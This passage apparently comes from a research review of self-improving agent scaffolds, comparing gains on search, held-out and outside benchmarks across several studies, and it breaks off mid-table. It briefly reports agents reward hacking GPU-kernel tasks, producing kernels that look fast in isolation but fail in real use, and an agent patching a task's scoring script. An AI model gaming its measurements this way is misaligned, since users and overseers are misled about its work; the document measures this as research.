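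| Seed agent, one attempt | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling: five independent attempts | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement: each attempt builds on the last | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Scaffold evolution: one shared scaffold for all tasks | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Scaffold evolution: a separate scaffold for each task | 75.5 | 85.6 |

The gap between 69.7 and 82.0 overstates how far evolution trails parallel sampling. In parallel sampling, the tests are used to pick which of the five attempts to return, so a task counts as solved if any attempt passes. The 69.7 is for single attempts with the evolved scaffold. In the last column, which treats the two methods alike, evolution is only 3 points behind.

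Parallel sampling needs tests for every new task, and it produces nothing that helps with the next one. An evolved scaffold could be worth having despite a lower score here if it raises the success rate on new tasks.

In another comparison, the methods had no test results to work from and relied on the model's own judgement. The shared evolved scaffold averaged 67.4, below the seed agent at 68.2 and parallel sampling at 72.3. With GPT-5.4, evolution lowered the score from 75.3 to 69.7.

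### A test on 34 new tasks

Wang, Zhu and colleagues then split the benchmark. AHE rewrote the scaffold using 45 tasks, and the researchers picked the version that did best on another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34.

| Model | Seed agent | Evolved agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 | −1.4 |
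| Average | 63.2 | 63.2 | 0.0 |

They conclude that the rewrites overfitted, meaning that the changes were shortcuts for the search tasks instead of better general design. They contrast this result with the gains on tasks the search had used. But even on those tasks, the shared scaffold had gained only 2.1 points in single attempts, so there was little gain to lose through overfitting. The larger rise, to 79.0, came from counting five attempts.

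The evidence for overfitting in the logs is mixed. The clearest examples of memorised fixes, such as command sequences and facts about a particular dataset, come from the variant that evolved a separate scaffold for each task. The rewrites of the shared scaffold were more general, and included reminders to produce the required files early, a counter for the remaining turns and a check for missing output. Perhaps these changes didn't help much on any task.

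The test could also easily have missed a true gain of 5 points. Each score comes from two runs on 34 tasks, or 68 attempts, so the changes of +1.2 and −1.4 points each amount to about one attempt. If variation between reruns accounts for the same share of the error as it does on SWE-bench Verified, the average change has a standard error of about 3 points.

Choosing the version on only ten tasks added more luck, so the researchers could easily have passed over a better scaffold.

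Doubling the short five-round search did not help. With ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63.0 on the test tasks, 0.3 points below the seed agent. However, the researchers tested only one evolution method, on a benchmark that may leave little room for improvement, unlike the games on which they found large gains.

### Sixteen lineages

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Beneath the Surface*, tested four methods, all with GPT-5.4:

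- AHE, which always modifies the newest usable version.
- HyperAgents, which can also rewrite its own improvement procedure.
- A-Evolve, which turns lessons from past attempts into new guidance and code.
- GEPA, which reflects on past attempts and keeps agents that are the best at particular tasks.

Each method ran for 20 rounds on two scaffolds (MiniSWE and Codex) and two benchmarks (τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2), for a total of 16 lineages. The 97 banking tasks were split into 50 for training, 20 for validation and 27 for testing, and the 89 terminal tasks into 50, 19 and 20. Every seed agent and final agent then ran eight times on every task.

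They used these runs to calculate reliability (the share of all attempts that succeed) and coverage (the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in eight attempts).

Reliability on the test tasks rose in 10 of the 16 lineages. It rose in seven of the eight lineages that used AHE or HyperAgents, which the researchers group together because both concentrate on re-engineering the agent's implementation. It rose in three of the eight that used A-Evolve or GEPA.

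The published figure for each split is its contribution to the change on the whole benchmark, not the change in the split's own success rate. For AHE with MiniSWE on Terminal-Bench 2, the test figure is +1.8 points, which is 13 more successes on test tasks divided by the 712 attempts at all 89 tasks. Only 160 of those attempts were at test tasks, so the success rate on test tasks rose by 8.1 points. The next table converts all 16 figures this way.

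| Change in test reliability (points) | Banking, MiniSWE | Banking, Codex | Terminal, MiniSWE | Terminal, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | +4.2 | +5.6 | +8.1 | +2.5 |
| HyperAgents | −0.5 | +1.9 | +3.1 | +3.1 |
| A-Evolve | +0.5 | −1.9 | +4.4 | −4.4 |
| GEPA | −0.5 | −0.5 | +6.3 | −6.9 |

After the same conversion, AHE and HyperAgents gained an average of 5.7 points on the training tasks and 3.5 on the test tasks, so about 60% of the gain carried over. A-Evolve and GEPA had no average gain on either set, so their main problem was finding improvements rather than getting them to generalise.

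The variation in scores between passes suggests a rerun error of about 3 points for each entry in the table and about 1.5 points for the average of 3.5. If each lineage were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 10 of 16 would rise about 23% of the time, and at least seven of eight about 4% of the time. These percentages assume that the lineages are independent, but those with the same scaffold and benchmark share a seed agent, so one unluckily low set of seed scores would make all four methods look better.

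Results on the validation tasks weaken this finding somewhat. AHE and HyperAgents score new versions on the training tasks, so for them the validation tasks are close to a second held-out set. On Terminal-Bench with Codex, their validation reliability fell by 6.6 and 7.9 points, and combining the validation and test tasks turns their test gains into losses of about 2 points. The other six lineages of these two methods still gain 3 to 6 points.

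Of the 11 final agents that were more reliable than their seed agents across the full benchmarks, eight also cost more per attempt. AHE's MiniSWE agent for Terminal-Bench cost less, at $0.64 per attempt compared with $0.77 for its seed agent, so its large test gain did not come from extra spending.

### Tasks gained and tasks lost

All 16 final agents solved some tasks that their seed agent had never solved, and failed some that the seed had solved. With HyperAgents and MiniSWE on the banking tasks, the final agent gained 13 tasks and lost 10. Its reliability rose by 5.2 points on the whole benchmark, but that figure alone doesn't show the ten losses.

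Some of this turnover would occur without any rewriting. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If researchers tested the same agent twice, with eight attempts each time, it would solve that task in only one of the two tests almost half the time. Comparing two sets of runs from each seed agent would show how much turnover to expect from chance. Wang, Wang and colleagues did compare the first four passes with the last four, and on the banking tasks some overall changes were gains in one set of passes and losses in the other.

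Some changes on single tasks are too large to be luck, and the logs help to explain them:

- One terminal task asks for a single source file. The seed agent left test files beside it and passed once in eight attempts, while the HyperAgents version left only the required file and passed all eight times.
- On a task that involves repairing a damaged database, the seed agent destroyed a log file while inspecting it and never succeeded. GEPA's version copied the file first and succeeded seven times.
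- One bank customer wanted several things done. AHE's version stopped after opening a checking account and never succeeded, although the seed agent had passed five times.

Copying files before changing them would help with many kinds of work. Stopping too early is a fault that applies just as widely, and a search that uses only the total score can fail to remove it.

The researchers used their findings to design a fifth method, which gives more weight to avoiding losses. It raised reliability by 3.5 to 7.9 points on the whole benchmarks and usually lost fewer tasks than the others. The figures include the training tasks, and the design drew on the earlier results for the test tasks, so these are not held-out results.

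### Tests on outside benchmarks

Wang, Wang and colleagues also tested the final agents on benchmarks not used in the search. They ran the banking agents on τ²-bench, which has 278 customer service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, and the terminal agents on DeepSWE, which has 113 long programming tasks.

| Outside benchmark | Scaffold | Seed coverage | Change in coverage | Seed reliability | Change in reliability |
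|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | MiniSWE | 96.2% | −0.7 to +1.5 | 84.0% | +0.8 to +2.7 |
| τ²-bench | Codex | 97.5% | −1.0 to −0.7 | 87.0% | −2.0 to +0.3 |
| DeepSWE | MiniSWE | 57.5% | −2.7 to +4.4 | 23.5% | −2.3 to −0.2 |
| DeepSWE | Codex | 77.0% | +1.8 to +8.0 | 45.1% | −2.1 to +3.1 |

Coverage fell for seven of the eight banking agents and rose for seven of the eight terminal agents. But the falls were tiny, and coverage on τ²-bench had almost no room to rise because the seed agents already solved nearly every task at least once. The contrast between the two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of which kind of training carries over better.

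Reliability often moved in the opposite direction from coverage. All four MiniSWE agents became more reliable on τ²-bench, though three of them lost coverage. On DeepSWE, AHE's Codex agent solved nine more tasks at least once but solved others less consistently, so its reliability went from 45.1% to 45.0%. The added coverage helps a user who can run the agent eight times and check the results, but not one who runs it once. Average reliability hardly changed on either outside benchmark.

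### Why the two studies differ

Both studies ran AHE with GPT-5.4 on a version of Terminal-Bench, so the method alone cannot explain the difference. Several other things varied.

| | Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Wang, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution methods | AHE | AHE and three others |
| Rounds | 5, or 10 in one repeat | 20 |
| Benchmark version | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 2 |
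| Seed agent's score with GPT-5.4 | 75–76% | 66% (MiniSWE), 70% (Codex) |
| Test attempts per agent | 34 tasks, 2 each | 20 tasks, 8 each |
| Searches per combination | 2 | 1 |

The ten-round repeat with Claude Opus 4.6 does not rule out a gain from a longer search. On Terminal-Bench 2, all four final agents from AHE and HyperAgents came from round 17 or later, which suggests that useful changes were still accumulating long after the tenth round.

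The seed agents also had different amounts of room to improve. AHE raised the MiniSWE agent from 65.9% to 70.2% on the whole benchmark, still below the score where Wang, Zhu and colleagues started. Some of that difference may come from the tasks, because version 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks, including some with outdated software dependencies or instructions that did not match their tests.

The results contradict each other less than they seem to. A gain of 3.5 points is well within the uncertainty around the average change of 0.0, and the uncertainty for GPT-5.4 alone also includes the 8.1 points that AHE gained with MiniSWE. A more decisive experiment would run AHE for 20 rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, several times each from a weak and a strong seed agent, with eight attempts at every test task.

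### Results from larger held-out sets

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the loss more precisely in *HarnessCompass*. They drew 50 search tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified and kept the other 450 for testing. They compared AHE with their own method, HarnessCompass, using GPT-5.4 and the same minimal seed agent for both.

| Method | Rounds | Gain on 50 search tasks | Gain on 450 held-out tasks |
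|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | 20 | +9.0 | +3.1 |
| HarnessCompass | 5 | +12.0 | +8.8 |

About a third of AHE's gain survived on the held-out tasks, compared with almost three quarters of HarnessCompass's. HarnessCompass bans edits that mention a particular task, test or piece of a project's code, and requires any new rule to state when it applies. With this ban but without the method's other two main features, the agent gained 8.0 points on the search tasks and 6.8 on the held-out tasks.

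The researchers then added a feature that prompts the agent to report what it found difficult about its scaffold. The score on the 50 search tasks rose by another 4 points, but the held-out score fell by 2.6, so the feature would have looked like an improvement on the search tasks alone. The full method restored the held-out score by improving parts of the scaffold separately and then merging the edits. The designers ran these tests on their own method, and small differences between its versions could be noise, but the 8.8-point gain is too large for rerun error to explain.

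The gains also varied by project. The score rose by 9.2 points across all 500 tasks, but by 10.8 on Django and 22.8 on Sphinx, the only two projects in the Darwin Gödel Machine's first 60 tasks. At those rates, a set of 35 Django and 25 Sphinx tasks would show a gain of about 16 points. The gains from the Darwin Gödel Machine's rewrites may have varied across projects in a different way, but this example shows how a narrow subset can overstate a real improvement.

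### Why the seed agent matters

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, found large gains on held-out Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks after only five rounds. The search used 60 terminal tasks and tasks from four other benchmarks, and left out 29 terminal tasks. The same model solved the tasks and rewrote the scaffold.

| Model | Held-out terminal tasks | Average change on five benchmarks (95% interval) |
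|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.7 → 84.7 | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3 | 50.6 → 63.2 | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46.0 → 56.3 | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.2 → 55.2 | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

GPT-5.6 Sol's evolved scores are averages over three separate searches. The searches' overall averages differed by less than a point, so the gain did not depend on one lucky run. Picking the highest-scoring version did not inflate the results either, because Xu accepted every new version that ran and tested the one left after the fifth round.

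The seed agent had only 49 lines of code and lacked some basic protections. It had no limit on how long a command could run, and one very long output could exceed the model's input limit and end the task. All four models fixed both problems within two rounds. For GPT-5.6 Sol, almost all the gain came from attempts that had previously crashed or run out of time. Fixes like these carry over to new tasks because the faults do not depend on the task, but a search that starts from a sounder scaffold has fewer such faults to fix.

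Repairing the seed agent does not explain all the results. More than half of GLM-5.3's gain came from tasks on which the seed agent had finished normally but given a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Luna made its agent worse on average. It added a feature that deleted old messages when a conversation grew long, then tightened the limit over several rounds. The agent lost customers' requests and kept searching until time ran out. Xu's system never compared the scores of old and new versions, so it did not reject these changes.

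Huang and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. In *Evo-Bench*, all nine improving models raised the agent's score on the 448 held-out tasks, by 6.2 to 16.6 points from a baseline of 29.7. Search tasks make up 40% of the overall score but account for about 13 of the best model's 16.6-point gain. The seed agent lacked web tools, which help on new search tasks as well as old ones. On office work, scores changed by −0.6 to +3.3 points in single runs. These changes may be mostly noise, since identical versions of one agent differed by up to 2.2 points even on the overall validation score.

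*Evo-Bench* therefore provides strong evidence that scaffold evolution can do more than memorise its search tasks. It does not show how large the gains would be on an ordinary benchmark, because Huang and colleagues selected tasks that respond to scaffold changes and matched the difficulty of the search and held-out sets.

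## Do the gains carry over to other benchmarks and kinds of work?

Held-out tasks usually come from the same benchmark as the search tasks, so the agent has the advantage of a familiar format and grading method. A transfer test removes that advantage by trying the finished agent on a benchmark, programming language or kind of work that did not guide the search.

### Swapping benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's two main runs on the other run's benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the seed agent and 30.7% for the agent evolved on Polyglot. Its gain over the seed agent was about 89% of the gain from evolving on Polyglot itself.

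Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was much weaker than the reverse. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the seed agent and 50.0% for the agent evolved on SWE-bench. Its gain of 4.5 points was only 15% of the 30-point gain from evolving on SWE-bench directly.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rewrites reflect general skill rather than overfitting, because neither search had access to the other benchmark. The SWE-bench agent's result supports this well. It solved 65 of the 225 Polyglot tasks (28.9%), 33 more than the seed agent, a gain of nearly four standard errors. It solved only four fewer than the Polyglot agent, whose score includes the 50 tasks used in selecting it. On the other 175 tasks, the Polyglot agent solved an estimated 28.6%, so the two agents were probably about equally good on new exercises.

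The Polyglot agent's result is weaker evidence because luck could explain much of it. The gain of 4.5 points equals nine tasks out of 200, or about one and a half times the standard error from reruns.

### Was it the tasks or the model?

SWE-bench tasks may lead to more general rewrites than Polyglot tasks, but the contrast could also come from the models used to solve the tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the SWE-bench tasks and o3-mini solved the Polyglot tasks, although Claude rewrote the agents in both runs.

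The baselines indicate which model each cross-test used. The Polyglot baseline is 14.2%, which implies o3-mini, because that is the seed agent's score with o3-mini, while with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it scores 32.0%. The 20.0% baseline on SWE-bench implies Claude. Each agent therefore switched to a new benchmark and a new model at the same time.

Zhang and colleagues also tested each agent on its own benchmark with other models. Combining all these results helps to separate the two changes:

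| Agent | SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 20.0% | 23.0% | 14.2% | 32.0% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench | 50.0% | 33.0% | 28.9% | – |
| Evolved on Polyglot | 24.5% | – | 30.7% | 33.3% |

When the same model was used on both benchmarks, each agent gained more on the unfamiliar benchmark than on its own. With o3-mini, the SWE-bench agent gained 10 points on SWE-bench and 14.7 on Polyglot. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Polyglot agent gained 1.3 points on Polyglot and 4.5 on SWE-bench. The change of model may therefore explain the Polyglot agent's weak transfer.

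The results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet follow the same pattern. The SWE-bench agent's gain on SWE-bench rose to 40.5 points (its score went from 19.0% to 59.5%), while the Polyglot agent gained only 1.2 points on Polyglot (from 35.6% to 36.8%). Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements work across models. But the Polyglot agent's gain with each of the two Claude models is only about three tasks out of 225, which is well within the noise.

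One possible explanation is that o3-mini worked badly with the seed agent's scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.0% of Polyglot with that scaffold, more than twice o3-mini's initial score. After the search, o3-mini reached 30.7%. The rewrites may have mostly fixed problems that o3-mini had and the Claude models did not.

The tasks may still have played a part. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's SWE-bench score could have risen by at least 30 points, but the Polyglot search found few of the changes that could have raised it. Repeating the search with Claude solving the Polyglot tasks would show whether the tasks or o3-mini was the reason it found so few.

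The evidence of general skill is therefore much stronger for the SWE-bench agent, which improved with three models and on a second benchmark. However, its SWE-bench tests with other models reused the 200 tasks from the search, so only the Polyglot result combines a new model with new tasks.

### One language instead of six

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of task choice directly when they ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine only on Python tasks from Polyglot.

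The agent from the Python-only run was slightly better at Python than the best agent from the ordinary six-language run, but worse at the other languages. It was still far better than the seed agent and Aider in languages its search had not used, which Sakana AI says include Rust, C++ and Go.

The result suggests that choosing Python tasks pushed the search somewhat towards Python, but that most of the improvement did not depend on the language. For instance, tools for viewing and editing files work much the same way on Python and Rust code.

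The experiment has limits. A slight advantage in Python could be noise, because Polyglot has only a few dozen tasks per language and results may vary from one search to the next. The languages also share many exercises, so an agent that moves from Python to Java often faces a familiar kind of problem. Switching languages is a much smaller change than going from short exercises to repairs in large projects.

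### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Lite

Wang and colleagues, who built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, ran a larger search with 8,000 individual tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They then tested the best agent on SWE-bench Lite, though the search had already used 93 of its 300 tasks.

Comparing their scores with and without the 93 shared tasks also gives the results on those tasks alone. GPT-5 mini solved the tasks in every row.

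| Tasks | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 53.2% | 61.4% | 8.2 points |
| SWE-bench Lite, 93 shared tasks | 64.5% | 68.8% | 4.3 points |
| SWE-bench Lite, 207 unseen tasks | 34.8% | 40.1% | 5.3 points |

The gain on unseen tasks was about two thirds of the gain on the search tasks. It was slightly larger than the gain on the shared tasks, so there is no sign that the agent had adapted to the shared tasks in particular. But a gain of 5.3 points is only 11 tasks out of 207, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

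Both sets come from the original SWE-bench, with the same kind of Python repairs and the same marking. The experiment is therefore closer to a held-out test than to a test on a new kind of work. None of the 207 unseen tasks is in the human-checked set, so more of them may be faulty. This could help explain why both agents scored lower on them.

Wang and colleagues also compared the evolved agent with SWE-agent, a good human-built agent. With GPT-5 mini, the two performed about equally well on the unseen tasks, with the evolved agent solving 40.1% and SWE-agent 39.6%, a difference of one task.

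Two further results are harder to interpret. The evolved agent scored 57.3% on SWE-bench Lite with GPT-5, slightly above the best officially checked result at the time, which used Claude 4 Sonnet. It also scored 27.0% on SWE-bench-Live Lite with GPT-5.1 Codex mini, above the previous best of 24.7%. Both times, the competing agents ran on different models, and there is no score for the starting agent with the new model. The evolved agent remains competitive, but these results don't show how much the search contributed.

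### A search on varied research tasks

AIDE² offers a broader test, because Srikanth and colleagues guided its search with machine-learning, algorithm and scaffold tasks together.

On each task, the research agent edits a working program until it has spent a fixed amount of money, then chooses one solution to return. It sees only public scores as it works, but its grade is the average private score of the solutions it returns over several attempts at each task. The fixed budget prevents an agent from raising its grade simply by spending more.

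Gemini 3 Flash solved the tasks. A separate agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 read the earlier versions and their grades, then proposed each rewrite, so the evolving agent did not write its own changes in the main run. The separate agent was Weco AI's production agent, which people there had developed over two years.

The run took eight days and produced 99 rewrites. Seven set a new best grade and became the basis for later ones, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778, above the human-built agent's 0.749. Two further runs produced only two and four accepted rewrites.

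The private scores changed the course of the search. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best version on the public score, so a search that used public scores to select rewrites could have accepted them and built on a different agent.

Even with private scores, some of the seven accepted rewrites may have beaten the versions they replaced only by luck. The seven raised the grade by about 0.011 each on average, while Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs.

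One change in the final agent was a patch for a single search task. It stopped the task's private scoring script from failing on every test case whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired a broken test instead of exploiting it. The patch may still have raised the grade without making the agent better at other work.

### Four outside benchmarks

For the outside tests, Srikanth and colleagues used two agents from the run with seven accepted rewrites. These were version 47, the best in the first half of the run, and version 85, the final winner. The table shows average scores with one standard error.

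| Benchmark | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: algorithm contests | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench: machine-learning contests | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench: machine-learning research code | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2: weather forecasting | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

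Both evolved versions beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks. This is a better result than in *Beneath the Surface*, where average reliability hardly changed on outside benchmarks.

Version 85's results against the human-built agent were less consistent. Version 85 was clearly better on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent was a weak baseline there, scoring no higher than the starting agent. On FML-Bench, where the human-built agent had outscored six other research agents, version 85 only matched it. On MLE-Bench, version 85 led by about one standard error.

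Srikanth and colleagues all work for Weco AI, which also developed the starting agent and the human-built agent. The company has an interest in the result, so an independent test against other companies' agents would be useful.

Version 47 scored higher on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, while version 85 scored higher on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Only the difference on ALE-Bench is clearly larger than the noise. The search kept raising the average grade after version 47, but most of the later progress did not carry over beyond algorithm contests. Averaging over varied tasks favours agents that are good overall, which may not be the best at each kind of work.

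ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and FML-Bench contain new tasks from the kinds of work that guided the search. WeatherBench 2 tests weather forecasting, which was not part of the search. The agent had to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting program and was scored on how much better the forecasts became.

Each agent made three attempts at this one problem. Both evolved versions found similar changes to the program's numerical methods every time. The starting agent and the human-built agent each found a comparable solution at most once. The field was new, but the agent's job was still to edit code to raise a numerical score. The test shows that the improvements can carry over to another scientific subject, but it doesn't show whether they carry over to work without such a score.

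The changes to the agent help to explain why the gains carried over. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put the full history of its attempts into each prompt. Version 85 does both differently:

- It labels solutions by one of five strategies, such as a conservative edit or an aggressive rewrite. A formula balances strategies that have scored well against those it has tried less often. Every five steps, it also tries a different strategy on the best solution so far.
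- It replaces the full history with a short summary. By the end of a run, this made prompts about seven times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench.

Shorter prompts leave more of the budget for further attempts, whatever the subject. They also prevent a failure that ended five of the starting agent's FML-Bench runs early, when its prompts became too long for the model. Some of the gain therefore came from fixing a weakness in the starting agent, as in Xu's study.

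The benefit also depends on the model. With a larger budget, version 85 had a higher average score than the starting agent on both ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. On ALE-Bench, Gemini with version 85 (1858) scored higher than Fable with the starting agent (1796). But on MLE-Bench, the gain with Fable was within one standard error.

Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether self-improvement had the side effect of changing how often agents reward hacked when optimizing GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The agents made kernels faster in an isolated speed test, and the researchers then checked whether the kernels were still faster when used to train a real model. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it lost more than half of its speedup or crashed. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for version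 85, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. The drop from the starting agent is substantial, but version 85 and the human-built agent differ by only three cases out of 38.

They then tested whether version 47 was also better at improving agents. They ran three 50-step searches with version 47 proposing the rewrites and three with the human-built agent proposing them. The final grades averaged 0.780 with version 47 and 0.782 with the human-built agent. Version 47 had become better at the research tasks, but there was no clear evidence that it was better at self-improvement.

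### Outside programming

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the Darwin Gödel Machine's search method works when the fitness tasks are not programming exercises. They used two kinds of work in the same run. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In robotics, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's performance during training.

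The next table gives the median test score from five runs of 100 rounds, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| HyperAgents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
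| Existing human-built solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The original system failed largely because its diagnosis instructions were written for coding agents. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote those instructions for the new work, the same kind of search succeeded. The part of the system that proposed improvements therefore had to suit the new fitness tasks.

HyperAgents can rewrite that part itself. It did better than the original system in both kinds of work. Its median scores were also slightly higher than those of the version adapted by hand, but not by a statistically significant margin. This suggests that the system can replace some of the human adaptation, but not that it adapts better than people do.

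The starting score of 0.0 in paper review exaggerates the gains, because the starting agent failed to give its answers in the required format. Guessing at random between "accept" and "reject" would score about 0.5, so much of the rise to 0.710 came from learning the answer format. The original system's interval extends to 0.510, so some of its runs may have fixed the format without getting much better than guessing.

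The testing rules also linked the two kinds of work. If an agent failed a small first test in either one, it received no full evaluation in either. An agent that reviewed papers well could therefore go without a full evaluation because its reward functions did not run, which may have slowed the search.

In the robotics test, the agents wrote reward functions for walking forward during the search. In the final test, they had to make the robot raise its body as high as possible, which works best if it jumps. HyperAgents' agents nearly always got the robot to jump, while those from the version adapted by hand often only got it to stand tall. The improvements therefore carried over to a different movement, though with the same robot and simulator.

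On programming, HyperAgents did about as well as the original. Its median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7% over five runs. Most of the improvement carried over to tasks outside the search subset. The gain was 20 points on the 50 search tasks and about 18 points on the other 175, assuming the agents solved as many of the 50 tasks as before.

### What carried over to mathematics grading

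Zhang and colleagues then moved agents from the paper review and robotics runs to a third kind of work, grading solutions to Olympiad-level math problems. A HyperAgents agent has one part that solves tasks and another that proposes changes, so the researchers could test which part was responsible for any transfer.

The researchers took one agent from each of the five earlier runs, favouring agents whose descendants had improved quickly. Each search then lasted 50 rounds, and the part that proposed changes stayed fixed throughout.

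| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Median improvement in grading accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task-solving part | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Change-proposing part | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Almost all of the benefit came from the part that proposes changes. The task-solving code had adapted to paper review and robotics tasks, and it scored zero on mathematics at first. The part that proposes changes had gained features that don't depend on the subject, such as a record of how each version performed and a memory of what earlier changes had achieved. One stored note described a version of the paper reviewer as accurate but too harsh, and included a plan to combine its critical reasoning with the better balance of a later version.

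By contrast, agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced a median improvement of 0.0 on mathematics. The instructions people had written for paper review and robotics did not help with mathematics.

The starting score was again zero because of a formatting failure, so part of the 0.630 improvement came from learning to answer in the right form. The advantage also looks smaller in a longer comparison. After 200 rounds in which the whole agent could change, searches that began with transferred agents reached 0.640 and those that began with the original starting agent reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred agents provided a head start, but there is little evidence that they led to a better final result.

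Another test avoided the formatting problem. Zhang and colleagues began with ProofAutoGrader, a human-built grader, and combined it with a transferred component that proposes changes. After 200 rounds, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full grading benchmark, which includes tasks that guided the search, and from 67.0% to 70.0% on the separate test tasks.

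## What happens when people do not supply the fitness tasks?

Running a search without fitness tasks helps show how much they contribute. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* introduces ELITE, a system that rewrites a coding agent for ten rounds without running any version on a benchmark task. On 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, its final agents scored almost as high as agents from searches guided by those same tasks.

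### How ELITE works

Each round has five steps:

1. Propose. A language model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes. It then proposes seven different improvements, each with a weakness in the code and a way to fix it.
2. Build. The agent carries out each proposal in a separate copy of the same parent, which yields seven children.
3. Check. A script rejects any child that does not compile, cannot load its tools or has changed files it should not touch.
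4. Merge. The agent reads summaries of the remaining children and the full code of the most promising ones, usually one to three. It works out which changes complement, duplicate or conflict with each other, then writes the compatible ones into a fresh copy of the parent.
5. Check again. Short scripted trials confirm that the merged agent calls its tools correctly and stops when it should. If it fails, the next round starts from the old parent.

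In one round, for instance, one child agent reported whether a shell command had failed, and another could read very long output without timing out. Merging the two produced an agent that did both.

The researchers compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines, using the same seed agent and models. The two Gödel Machines used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches. None of the three searches used SWE-bench Verified or Polyglot, and the tests on those benchmarks had 50 tasks each.

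| Agent | Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Verified | Polyglot | Pro, Qwen-3.7-Plus | Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 33.3% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 50.0% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 48.3% | 54.0% | 58.0% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 45.6% | 56.7% | 61.3% |

The DeepSeek figures average three full searches per method. With Qwen, ELITE had three searches and the others had one each.

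With DeepSeek, ELITE finished less than two tasks behind the best method on SWE-bench Pro. The comparison slightly favours the other two methods, because they picked their final agents by their scores on these tasks. On the other two benchmarks, every ELITE run beat every run of the other methods. ELITE also took less money and time, at about $8 and 5 hours per search, compared with $45 and 43 hours for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

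### What did the task scores add?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents gained 26.7 points on the tasks that guided them and nothing on the other benchmarks. Overfitting could explain this, but a version of ELITE that built only one change per round had no task scores to overfit to, and it still gained 21.7 points on SWE-bench Pro and nothing elsewhere. The seed agent may instead have had weaknesses that mattered most on SWE-bench Pro.

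ELITE also tried more changes. Its reported speed implies about 80 rewrites per DeepSeek search, compared with about 25 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 59 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Its better transfer could therefore come partly from trying and combining more ideas, not only from ignoring the benchmark.

Other versions of ELITE separate these influences better. The researchers ran most of them once, with DeepSeek.

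| Version | Pro | Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELITE (three runs) | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
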